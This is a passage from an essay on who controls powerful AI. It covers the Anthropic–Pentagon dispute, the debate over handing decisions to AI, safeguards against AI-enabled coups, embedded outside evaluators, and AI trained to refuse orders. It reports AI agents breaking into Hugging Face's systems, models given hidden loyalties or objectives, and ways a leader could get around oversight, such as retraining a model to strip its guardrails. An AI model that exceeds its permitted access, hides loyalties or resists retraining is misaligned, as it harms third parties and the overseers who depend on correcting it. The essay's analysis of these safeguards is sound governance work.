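Musk has asked for control more openly than his rivals. In October 2025 he told Tesla investors that he would not feel comfortable building a "robot army" without a strong influence over it. He said he wanted enough votes to be hard to remove, but not so many that shareholders couldn't fire him if he went insane. That is a sensible principle, but he has not applied it at SpaceX, which took over his AI company xAI in early 2026. When SpaceX went public that June, it gave Musk shares with extra votes.

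xAI also showed how an owner's opinions can get into a model without anyone ordering it. In July 2025 users noticed that Grok, its chatbot, sometimes searched for Musk's posts before answering questions on controversial subjects. The company said that it had not intended this and changed the instructions.

Mark Zuckerberg promises "personal superintelligence for everyone", as Quartz's *Mark Zuckerberg sees 'the beginning of a new era'* reports. Meta would still build and run the systems, and control of Meta is concentrated in Zuckerberg, who has more than half the votes although he owns less than 15 per cent of the shares. For years shareholders tried to raise children's safety at the company's annual meetings, and the company resisted them. In August 2026 it agreed to pay up to $18 billion to resolve claims on the subject, according to The Straits Times. Courts and state governments could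 force Zuckerberg to pay, even though the owners of most of Meta's shares could not get him to address their concerns.

At Google, Hassabis and the other founders of DeepMind spent years negotiating for a legal structure that would stop Google from having sole control of their most powerful AI. Google ended the talks in 2021. Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, still hold just over half the votes in its parent company.

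Google's employees once had more success in restraining the company than DeepMind's founders did. In 2018 about 4,000 of them signed a letter against Project Maven, which used AI to analyse drone footage for the Pentagon, and Google let the contract lapse. Google also promised not to build AI for weapons, but it dropped that promise in February 2025.

The data company Palantir, the most openly ideological of these companies, took over much of the work on Maven. In April 2026 it published a 22-point manifesto based on a book by its chief executive, Alexander Karp, and Nicholas Zamiska. The manifesto holds that Silicon Valley's engineers owe a moral debt to the United States and have a duty to help defend it. It treats AI weapons as inevitable, says the only question is who will build them, and dismisses debates about whether to build them as theatrical. It also describes some cultures as regressive.

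Parts of the manifesto resemble a self-justifying ideology. In them, national survival is the supreme good, companies like Palantir are needed to secure it, and people who hesitate are unserious. But the manifesto calls on engineers to serve an elected government, which can cancel Palantir's contracts, and its values are stated openly enough for voters to reject them. Palantir's founders have accepted weaker limits on their power within the company. Special shares let three of them, including Karp and Peter Thiel, together cast up to 49.999999 per cent of the votes even if they sell most of their ordinary shares.

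### Anthropic and the Defense Department

Karp thinks elected officials should decide how the military uses AI and that companies should supply it. Amodei accepted most of this, but Anthropic would not permit Claude to be used for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a human decision. Claude was already running on the military's classified networks in January 2026, when Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered his department to use only AI contracts that allowed "any lawful use".

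In late February Hegseth gave Amodei a deadline. If Anthropic did not give way, the government would either force it to cooperate under an emergency production law or label it a risk to the military supply chain, a measure designed for companies that a foreign enemy might use for sabotage. Amodei refused. On 27 February President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Claude, and Hegseth announced the label. He used two laws to impose it, according to Askhoma's *Anthropic Confidentially Files for What Could Be the Largest IPO Ever*.

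OpenAI signed its own agreement with the department within hours. It accepted lawful use in general but said its contract and technical safeguards ruled out the same two uses. Altman later admitted the deal had looked "opportunistic and sloppy", and OpenAI added clearer language on surveillance.

Meanwhile the military kept using Claude. The model helped identify and rank targets in Iran as part of Maven, according to a Washington Post report that Fortune (2026) summarises. Anthropic was therefore defending two particular limits and had no general objection to war.

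The government has a strong democratic argument. Voters can remove a president, and Congress can change the law, but nobody outside Anthropic chose Amodei. If a supplier may decide which lawful operations its product supports, an unelected executive is making part of the country's defence policy. Palmer Luckey, who founded the weapons company Anduril, asked whether elected leaders or corporate executives should regulate the military. Pentagon officials said existing law and policy already dealt with surveillance and autonomous weapons. Emil Michael, the department's technology chief, said people have to trust the military, at some level, to do the right thing.

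Michael was asking for the same kind of trust that Altman had asked for, although the military also answers to courts and Congress. Anthropic replied that the law had not caught up with AI. An agency can lawfully buy records of people's movements and web browsing, and AI could combine millions of such records into a detailed picture of every citizen's life. Congress never considered this when it wrote the rules. Amodei said present AI was too unreliable for autonomous weapons, but he accepted that they might one day be needed to defend democracy.

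Refusing to help is also different from taking control. A printer who declines to print a government's posters doesn't decide what the government may say. Anthropic wanted to limit what its own model did, and the Pentagon could buy from someone else, as it did that evening. The government also went beyond ending a contract. In March a judge in California suspended the punishment, and in August the court ruled that the label was unlawful retaliation, according to AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview*. In April an appeals court in Washington, hearing a separate challenge under the other law, declined to suspend the label while it considered the case.

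The August ruling limits how the government may treat a company that refuses, but it doesn't settle who should set the rules. The printer comparison works only while the customer can go to another printer. If one company's AI became so much better that an army could not fight without it, the company's refusal on grounds of conscience would amount to a veto over national defence. Anthropic's argument therefore gets weaker as the company becomes more successful. Hegseth's position has the opposite problem, because if every supplier had to allow any lawful use, a president with AI soldiers would face refusal only over clearly illegal orders.

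A law passed by Congress would have been a better source of limits than either man, because it would bind every supplier and the president, and voters could vote out the people who wrote it. Until such a law exists, a company is entitled to say no for itself, as long as it doesn't try to stop the government from using another supplier.

In June 2026 Amodei proposed mandatory testing of the most powerful models and said the government should be able to block or reverse their release if outside assessors found unacceptable risks. Soon afterwards the US government restricted access to some of Anthropic's newest models. Axios' *Anthropic-U.S. battle highlights AI power struggle* (2026) observes that the United States can now stop a model from spreading but has not settled who should make that decision or on what evidence. Without an agreed standard, people outside the government might be unable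 to tell whether it had stopped a dangerous model or punished a company it disliked.

### The argument over handing decisions to AI

In November 2026 Amodei had to defend himself against a different accusation, that he wanted neither voters nor executives to be in charge. On 25 November the news site Axios reported that executives at other companies were objecting to a view it called common inside Anthropic, that humanity should surrender some decisions to superintelligent AI. According to Yeni Şafak, Axios's sources said some employees close to Amodei agreed that people will and should hand over authority safely, and should not fight to keep it.

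The report mentioned a slide from several years earlier that had come out in a lawsuit. Obsolete, a newsletter critical of the AI industry, attributes the slide to Jared Kaplan, one of Anthropic's founders. The slide contained a question about the company's vision of a better world and, in brackets, the suggestion "utopia ruled by god in a box".

Amodei replied the same day in a post, which NDTV Profit reprints. He called it "absurd" to say that he wanted people to surrender their free will to AI. He wrote that supporters of autocracy have claimed for thousands of years that it makes better or faster decisions than democracy. He doubted this, but thought that even if it were true, people should not give up legitimacy or self-determination for efficiency. He thought the same argument applied "word for word" to government by AI. His essays had also warned against AI companies seizing power,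 which would include seizing it to give it to an AI.

He then distinguished letting AI govern from letting it do particular jobs. He thought that letting AI drive a car or design a cancer drug could save many lives, but that society might need to slow some uses that destroyed jobs. He also did not expect it to be safe for Claude to build its successors without meaningful human supervision. He added that rivals who repeated slogans about human control were selling much the same products.

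The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to 'surrender' free will to AI* compared his post with some of his earlier remarks. In February he had told The New York Times that "we really want to turn it over" to AI in life-critical cases, and in 2024 he had predicted that AI systems would be leaders and give orders to humans. The first remark is consistent with his post, because using AI to diagnose a disease doesn't put it in charge of a hospital's policy. The second is harder to reconcile with the post, although people often forecast things they would not choose. But Anthropic sells systems that make the forecast more likely to come true, and according to its share filing, Claude wrote more than 90 per cent of the company's code contributions in September.

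Altman had taken the other side earlier that month. He said that people should have "agency over the future", and that a cure for cancer was "a terrible sales pitch" if it cost them all control. Business Today's *Sam Altman warns of AI takeover* reports that he and Brockman strongly rejected even a gradual handover, and thought companies would have to guard against both accidental and deliberate transfers of control. Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI". TheWrap's *Meta AI Chief Warns Against Handing Over Society to Artificial Superintelligence* reports that he also doubted people could control a superintelligence a thousand times more capable than themselves, and called the idea that it was inevitable lazy.

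Altman and Wang had commercial reasons to distance themselves from Anthropic, which had just sold shares to the public in the largest offering ever. They also had a political reason, since rivals worried privately that talk of ceding control would turn politicians against the whole industry, though neither reason makes them wrong. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, told Axios that belief in an eventual handover was "extraordinarily common" among people who work on AI safety, but that only some of them thought it would be good. This probably explains much of the quarrel, because a listener can easily mistake a warning that AI will end up making most decisions for a recommendation.

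The evidence doesn't show that Amodei wants AI to govern. He has argued against it publicly and at length, and the slide was not his. But Axios's claim was about a view inside Anthropic, and Amodei answered mainly for himself. A chief executive can sincerely oppose a handover to AI while his company gradually makes one easier.

### Whether the public chose any of this

Obsolete argued that the quarrel left out a more basic objection. It said a legitimate democratic process would begin by asking the public whether to build a machine designed to replace human labour, and that no public would agree. In its view, Amodei had already decided for everyone by building it. Anthropic once asked about 1,000 Americans to help update Claude's constitution, but the company decided whether to ask them and what to do with the answers. Truthdig's *The Tyrannical Race to Build Superintelligence* makes a similar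 complaint, that AI companies praise democracy while releasing dangerous technology without people's consent.

The newsletter also quotes a September 2026 interview in which CBS asked Amodei whether he would give the technology to the government. He said he would give it to "the right combination of governments", because a single government could abuse it as easily as a company could. When the interviewer asked if he meant handing over Anthropic, he retreated to "some kind of oversight, some kind of joint governance", which would take years. Obsolete compares him to an entrepreneur who has built the first nuclear weapon and is open to the idea that governments might have a say.

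Amodei's worry about a single government is reasonable, given his dispute with the Pentagon. But he has said that AI as capable as a country full of geniuses might arrive within a year or two. If he is right, joint governance that takes many years to set up will arrive after he and a few others have made the most important decisions.

Someone who believes his product might kill everyone needs more permission than a normal inventor, and the people at risk have a stronger claim to be asked. Defenders of the companies can say that no public voted on electricity or the internet either, and that elected governments could have stopped AI and chose not to. Governments have had the chance, but the inventors of electricity did not warn of such a risk.

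Polls suggest that many Americans would be reluctant to trust AI companies. In an NBC News poll of registered voters in March 2026, 26 per cent had positive feelings about AI, 46 per cent had negative ones, and 57 per cent thought its risks outweighed its benefits. Those answers concern the technology more than the people who run it, but a Pew Research Center survey published in 2025 asked about the companies directly. It found that 59 per cent of American adults had little or no confidence in US companies to develop and use AI responsibly, so most did not share the trust in companies that Altman has invited. The survey also found that 62 per cent had little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively. People who doubt both may have no clear preference between Amodei and Hegseth.

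### Restraint when it costs something

By September 2026, leading AI researchers were saying publicly that the AI race had become too dangerous and that no company could safely slow down alone. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that racing ahead no matter what seemed "absurd" to anyone who understood the stakes (Axios, *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*, 2026). Days later, OpenAI told reporters that on 28 August it had begun training a much more powerful model, according to Fortune (2026). Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic the same week, warning that AI companies were gambling with people's lives.

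Some of Anthropic's earlier promises did not last. In 2023 it promised to define its next level of safety precautions before releasing a model that needed the current one. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* found that the company released such a model in May 2025 without fully defining the next level. A spokesperson answered that the company had revised the policy in 2024 and published the changes. In February 2026 Anthropic also dropped a pledge not to train more capable models unless it could guarantee adequate protections in advance, partly because it thought stopping would achieve little if its rivals continued. Both changes may have been sensible, but they show that a promise does little to bind a company that can rewrite it.

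On 30 November 2026 Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve its security and alignment. He said that no particular incident had prompted the delay and that smaller experiments would continue. Anthropic would also hold back the general release of new frontier models until it had better filters against misuse, and would wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research into more capable AI.

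Forecasters at the AI Futures Project, a research group, estimated that the six-week training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. Such a small effect is not surprising, because Anthropic's researchers can keep making discoveries while the big training run is delayed, and other companies have not stopped.

The delay is still some evidence about Amodei's motives. He announced it less than two weeks after Anthropic's shares began trading, when new investors were watching closely and OpenAI was training a stronger model. A leader who cared only about winning would have been less likely to do that. But such a leader might also see some advantage in looking careful, especially if he expected regulation, and six weeks is a fairly short delay. Other companies have claimed similar restraint. OpenAI paused a quarter of its production engineering projects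 to work on security after its AI agents broke into another company's systems, and Wang said Meta had delayed a model for months.

Each of these pauses was voluntary, and the people who began it could end it. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reports that the heads of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic have all called in writing for governments to regulate the most advanced AI. On the day Amodei announced his delay, Altman and Brockman proposed that companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. A shared limit would hurt each company less than stopping alone, because its rivals would have to stop too, so a leader who means what he says has good reason to support one even if it binds his own company first. Until there is such a limit, Anthropic's outside assessors can criticise its safety work, but the company's leaders will decide in January whether six weeks was long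 enough.

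## Safeguards that do not rely on the holder being good

In *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945), Karl Popper proposed asking how to organise institutions so that bad or incompetent rulers cannot do too much damage. He thought political philosophers since Plato had been wrong to ask instead who should rule, which they answered with the wise, the people or the working class. *Who Should Decide?* (Critical Rationalism, 2010) explains that people can rarely find a government whose goodness and wisdom they can rely on, so they should prepare for one that lacks both.

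Popper (1988), in *The open society and its enemies revisited*, defended majority votes as the best known way to remove bad rulers without bloodshed, but did not claim that majorities were usually right. He also noted that the ancient Athenians could banish a popular leader as a precaution, without trying him or considering him guilty. On Popper's approach, nobody has to accuse a power-holder of anything in order to limit his power, though a well-meaning one might take the limits as an insult.

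Donald Trump's view is closer to Plato's. In September 2026 he posted that the only guardrail AI needs is a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT", according to WSOC-TV's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point*. Even people who think Trump fits that description would need some protection from a later president who doesn't.

Popper's approach still needs decent people, since somebody has to count the votes honestly and officials have to accept the result. But many people share those tasks, and a country can survive even if some of them fail.

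### Four tests

Suppose Dr Reeves, the fictional project head who surrounded the White House with robots, had worked under some safeguard. Popper's question suggests four tests of whether it would have helped:

1. It works when the power-holder objects. A bad ruler will object to it, and so will a good ruler who is mistaken, because he doesn't know that he is mistaken.
2. Outsiders can see whether it works. Otherwise they have only his word for it.
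3. He cannot rewrite it alone. If he can, it lasts only until it gets in his way.
4. It still works when AI has replaced the people who used to refuse orders.

A court order against a president can pass the first three tests. But judges rely on police and officials to carry out their rulings. If AI systems that obeyed the president did those jobs, the president could ignore the court.

Human employees' ability to refuse is also limited now. After OpenAI's agreement with the Pentagon, Altman told employees that they might approve of one military action and oppose another, but "You don't get to weigh in on that", according to a transcript quoted by Techdirt. His argument was reasonable, since voters elect a government to make such decisions. But employees who disagree can still resign, while an AI workforce would have no such option unless its developers had trained it to refuse.

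A safeguard that fails some of these tests may still be useful. For example, a company's voluntary pause fails the first and third but could prevent an accident.

### Dividing authority over AI projects

Forethought's 2025 report on coups proposes rules about what AI may do, technical measures to enforce them, and ways for several independent groups to check on a project. The table shows some of these protections and how a determined leader might get around them.

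| Protection | What it would prevent | How a leader might get around it |
|---|---|---|
| Several officials must pass on or approve orders to military AI | One person commanding enough robots for a coup | Appoint loyal officials |
| Several companies supply military AI | One company's hidden loyalties reaching the whole army | Choose suppliers that all use the same company's AI to build their systems |
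| Several people must approve access to models without guardrails | A leader plotting with an adviser nobody else can consult | Retrain an ordinary model to remove its guardrails |
| Different teams write the rules, the training data and the code | One team inserting a hidden loyalty | Replace all the teams with AI that obeys him |
| Several groups keep a digital fingerprint of the finished model | Secret changes to the model later | Tamper with it before anyone takes the fingerprint |

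Auditors could also look for hidden loyalties, but they would need a lot of access. In an experiment that Forethought cites, researchers gave a model a hidden objective and asked teams to find it. Teams that could inspect the training data succeeded, while a team that could only question the model failed.

Forethought admits that a powerful leader could remove many of these protections while seizing power, and 80,000 Hours shares this worry. Some would be harder to remove than others, such as a supplier's terms of service, which a government cannot rewrite by itself, although the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic shows that it can punish a supplier for them. Forethought also expects many leaders to be opportunists. A leader might consider a coup only after an unrestricted AI told him that it would serve his aims and drew up a deniable plan. This is roughly what happened to Reeves, who acted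 on the advice of an AI that nobody else could consult. Moderate obstacles might stop someone like him, even if they wouldn't stop a committed plotter.

Countries can share authority too. Forethought cites as a precedent the Quebec Agreement of 1943, in which Britain and the United States promised not to use atomic bombs against anyone else without each other's consent. They coordinated their atomic work through a joint committee that included Canada. Britain gave its consent in July 1945. The next year Congress passed a law that ended most of the cooperation, and in 1948 Britain gave up its veto. By then the United States had little need for British scientists, so Britain had lost most of its bargaining power.

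Forethought opposes merging the leading AI projects unless other dangers make it necessary. Nobody outside a merged project would have AI strong enough to check its work, and if the project's own AI systems did the checking, they might have the same hidden loyalty they were meant to detect. To meet the fourth test, Forethought wants separate human teams to control different stages of development, even after AI could do all the work. That would slow the project down, so a leader who thought he was in a race would have a strong argument for dropping the separation.

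### Assessors inside the companies

In the autumn of 2026, AI companies began to let outside researchers work inside them. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, would have access similar to an employee's. In November OpenAI signed agreements with METR and three other groups. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes their tasks:

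- METR will assess alignment and monitoring.
- Apollo Research will test whether models could secretly work against their developers.
- Transluce will review OpenAI's own alignment tests.
- Goodfire will study what happens inside models during training.

The terms differ considerably, as a comparison of METR's access at Anthropic with Apollo's at OpenAI shows.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI |
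|---|---|---|
| Team | Six people with company computers and office space | Six people for four months |
| Talking to staff | Employees can share most information as they would with a colleague | OpenAI approves a list of employees and must hear of substantive talks with anyone else |
| Off limits | Customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture | Whatever OpenAI withholds for technical, security or intellectual property reasons |
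| Publication | Anthropic has no veto but can require redactions in narrow categories | OpenAI can request redactions of confidential information, including evidence |
| Reply to redactions | METR can say whether it thinks they were justified | Apollo can explain how they affect its conclusions |

The details about METR come from NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* and Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026). According to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Apollo also cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently.

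Altman had promised "employee-like access" in September. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, pointed out that none of OpenAI's assessors can read the company's internal messages and only two seem free to talk to employees. OpenAI answered that no standards exist yet for such assessments and that assessors can ask to speak to more people (Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026)). Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that OpenAI also acknowledged METR's work there would be narrower than METR had proposed.

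Anthropic compares its arrangement with METR to regulators' practice of stationing examiners inside the largest banks. But bank examiners work for the government, and a bank cannot ask them to leave. The regulator can also order the bank to stop what it is doing, whereas METR can only publish its findings, under an agreement that Anthropic chose to make. Such arrangements therefore do little to satisfy the first and third tests, though ending one would do some damage to a company's reputation.

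Redactions weaken them on the second test. In November METR reported that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, probably largely because AI was helping with the research. Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons business and science committee, asked for the full report. Anthropic refused, saying the redacted material could speed up other AI developers. White (2026), writing for Anthropic in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, acknowledged that the redactions make METR's work hard for others to verify. In a letter of the same title, Byrne (2026) asked for a confidential copy by 11 December.

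Anthropic's reason for not publishing has some merit, because publishing a way to build AI faster could make everyone less safe. It is a much weaker reason to refuse a confidential request from Parliament. If nobody else can see the evidence, the public has to rely on the judgement of METR, which depends on Anthropic for access.

Assessors do better on the fourth test. If AI replaced most of a company's researchers, a few outsiders could still see what was happening and warn the public. But they would have an enormous amount to read. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. When METR and another nonprofit, Redwood Research, investigated how it happened, their researchers had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, which they found less reliable than people.

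### What the law requires

The main federal arrangement for AI safety in the United States is voluntary. On 29 September 2026, Trump and executives of six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Trump called it morally binding, but Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up one of its terms as "police yourselves". According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, each company should monitor its models, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, hire an independent outside auditor, and make an independent board committee responsible for fixing problems. The accord sets no common auditor or testing method, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes.

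Some state laws are stricter. California requires the largest developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents, and it protects whistleblowers. In November, the state sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in, which its attorney general called one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control. A lawsuit passes the first test because OpenAI cannot refuse to be sued, but it usually comes after the damage is done.

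In Britain, Byrne's committee has proposed a regulator that could pause dangerous training, block a model's release and require independent checks of a company's safety claims. Ministers would decide how much risk to accept, and the AI Security Institute, the government's testing body, would supply the technical evidence. The institute currently depends on companies' cooperation, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill*. A regulator like this could pass the first three tests if it published its findings. But Parliament has not created one, and most leading companies train their models outside Britain. Andy Burnham, the prime minister, hopes the G20 countries will sign an AI agreement in November 2027.

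Companies also help to write the laws that would bind them. Anthropic sent Congress a draft bill that would override significant parts of state law. A critic said it would also make it very hard for the federal government to block a company's AI. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, thezvi found the draft stronger than a rival bill in some ways and weaker in others. Amodei defended the company by listing sacrifices it had made for safety, including supporting California's law. Legislators need advice from people who understand the technology, but they also need their own experts to judge that advice. The US government's AI testing centre gets about $10 million a year, roughly an eighth of its British counterpart's budget.

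Most of these measures restrain companies, but a president with obedient AI would need restraining too. Forethought recommends banning partisan use of government AI and giving legislators from all major parties information about the most powerful systems. But a law would still fail the fourth test if every official responsible for enforcing it were an AI that obeyed the president.

### AI trained to refuse

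Developers can meet the fourth test directly by training AI to refuse some orders, as soldiers and officials sometimes do. OpenAI's Model Spec, its counterpart to Anthropic's constitution for Claude, ranks instructions by their source, so businesses and users cannot override the most basic rules. OpenAI also says it will not let people use its models for mass surveillance or to erode participation in civic life.

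Anthropic forbids Claude to help with seizures of power, even when Anthropic itself asks. In less extreme cases, Claude should consider whether people are gaining power by fair means, whether courts, elections or the press can hold them to account, and whether they are acting openly.

The answers to these questions can conflict. Suppose AI soldiers had served in Moscow in September 1993, when President Boris Yeltsin dissolved a parliament that was blocking his reforms. The constitution didn't allow this, and the Constitutional Court ruled against him. Parliament declared his vice-president acting president. But Russians had elected Yeltsin directly, and most voters had backed him in a referendum that April, while the parliament dated from Soviet times. Armed supporters of parliament then attacked the television centre, and on 4 October Yeltsin's tanks shelled the parliament building.

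An AI that cared most about the law would have refused Yeltsin's orders, but one that cared most about recent votes might have followed them. It would have been safer for AI soldiers to refuse to attack either side, since people can usually correct a mistaken refusal later. But refusal isn't neutral when one side is already storming a television station. Human soldiers disagree with one another, so some will usually obey while others hesitate, whereas a million copies of one model would probably all make the same choice, even if it was a mistake.

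Making AI purely obedient would not avoid the problem. If a president told a robot army to restore order in the capital, the robots would still have to decide whom to arrest and how much force to use.

A leader could also hide a plot by dividing it into tasks that look innocent. One AI might draft a lobbying plan while another looks for weaknesses in a military network, as someone would do to fix them. Forethought therefore wants companies to record how people use their systems and to review those records for patterns that no single conversation would reveal.

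The company that trains the model also writes its rules. Anthropic wants Claude to refuse unethical requests openly, but not to deceive people, sabotage their work or resist retraining. Anthropic's leaders could therefore train a new version that does not refuse. Resisting retraining would prevent this, but it would also prevent anyone from correcting Claude when it misjudged who was legitimate. Anthropic's choice is safer while nobody can verify an AI's judgement, but it means that the refusal fails the third test.

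Other people could control the retraining instead. A company could be required to get an outside body's approval before changing the rules on seizing power, and auditors could check the model's fingerprint to confirm that nobody had altered it. Publishing the rules is useful but not enough, because a company might use a different version internally or announce a change quietly. According to Obsolete, when Anthropic dropped its 2023 promise to define its next safety level in advance, the main page listing its policy changes did not highlight this, though a linked document did.

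### Bargaining between value systems

AI that refuses to help with coups can stop one group from imposing its values by force, but people would still disagree about how to use the wealth AI produces. They could settle these disagreements by bargaining, which can leave each side with most of what it wants.

Suppose one group, the conservers, wants to leave Earth's wild places alone, and another, the settlers, wants to fill other star systems with happy people. Each group scores the future from 0 to 100. If they fight for control, the winner gets 100 and the loser gets 0. Under deal A, the conservers control Earth and the settlers control everywhere else, and each group scores the result 90. Under deal B, the settlers also control half of Earth, so the conservers score the result 60 and the settlers score it 98.

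The mathematician John Nash proposed choosing the deal with the highest product of the two sides' gains, measured against what each could expect without a deal.

| Settlers' chance of winning a fight | Product for deal A | Product for deal B | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 40 × 40 = 1,600 | 10 × 48 = 480 | Deal A |
| 85% | 75 × 5 = 375 | 45 × 13 = 585 | Deal B |
| 95% | Settlers refuse | 55 × 3 = 165 | Deal B |
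| 100% | Settlers refuse | Settlers refuse | No deal |

When the groups are evenly matched, both do much better by dividing the future than by fighting over it. As the settlers get stronger, the conservers get less from a deal, and once the settlers are certain to win, they gain nothing by bargaining. The conservers would then depend on the settlers' kindness to protect the Earth. Groups with different values therefore have good reason to make a deal before they know who will have the best AI.

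They would also need a way to enforce it. In 1598 Henry IV of France ended decades of religious war with the Edict of Nantes, which let Protestants worship in many places and hold fortified towns. His son took away their military strongholds in 1629. Protestants kept their right to worship after that, but only as long as the king chose to honor the edict, and Louis XIV revoked it 56 years later.

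Bargaining also rewards threats. The settlers could get better terms by threatening to burn the forests if the conservers refused them, so a fair procedure would have to disregard such threats. And a bargain can harm anyone who has no part in it. The men who wrote the US Constitution in 1787 compromised over slavery without consulting enslaved people. Animals, future generations and any AI systems that can suffer would need someone to represent them.

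### Delay, capture and deadlock

All these safeguards can hinder good decisions. Suppose three officials must independently review each order to a robot army. Each has a 10 per cent chance of approving an illegal order and a 10 per cent chance of rejecting a necessary one.

| Rule | Illegal order goes through | Necessary order fails |
|---|---|---|
| One official decides | 10% | 10% |
| Two of the three must agree | 3% | 3% |
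| All three must agree | 0.1% | 27% |

Requiring two of the three officials to agree reduces both kinds of mistake, but they need time to consult, and a president could fill all three posts with loyal friends. The United States accepts the danger of letting the president order a nuclear launch without anyone else's approval, partly because an incoming attack might leave only minutes to respond. AI could create similar pressure in a war that moved faster than people could follow.

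Overseers can also come to depend on those they oversee. Anthropic is paying Accenture, a consulting company, to evaluate it, although Anthropic says pooled or government funding would be better (Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*). Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years. An evaluator with that much at stake has a reason not to upset its client.

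Even unpaid evaluators can feel this pressure. METR and Redwood stood by their findings about the Hugging Face break-in, but said that worry about discouraging companies from inviting outsiders had influenced how they wrote and edited their report. The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* also reports that they received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last of their three visits, after they pointed out gaps. A regulator that could demand documents and paid its own inspectors would be less exposed, though its staff might still hope to work for an AI company later.

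Sharing power can also make it unclear who is responsible. Popper preferred two large parties to coalitions because voters cannot easily punish a government whose members all blame one another. If a company, an auditor and a regulator had all approved an AI system that caused a disaster, each could blame the other two. A law could reduce this problem by stating what each must check.

Giving everyone a veto can make it impossible to act. In the seventeenth and eighteenth centuries, any member of the Polish parliament could end its session and cancel everything it had passed. The rule protected the nobility from a tyrannical king or majority, but neighbouring powers bribed members to block reforms. Poland abolished the veto in 1791, and by 1795 its neighbours had divided up the whole country.

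The effect of deadlock depends on what the rules allow without a decision. A divided regulator prevents a company from training a more powerful model if the company needs a licence first, but training can continue if the company can start without permission and the regulator needs a majority to stop it.
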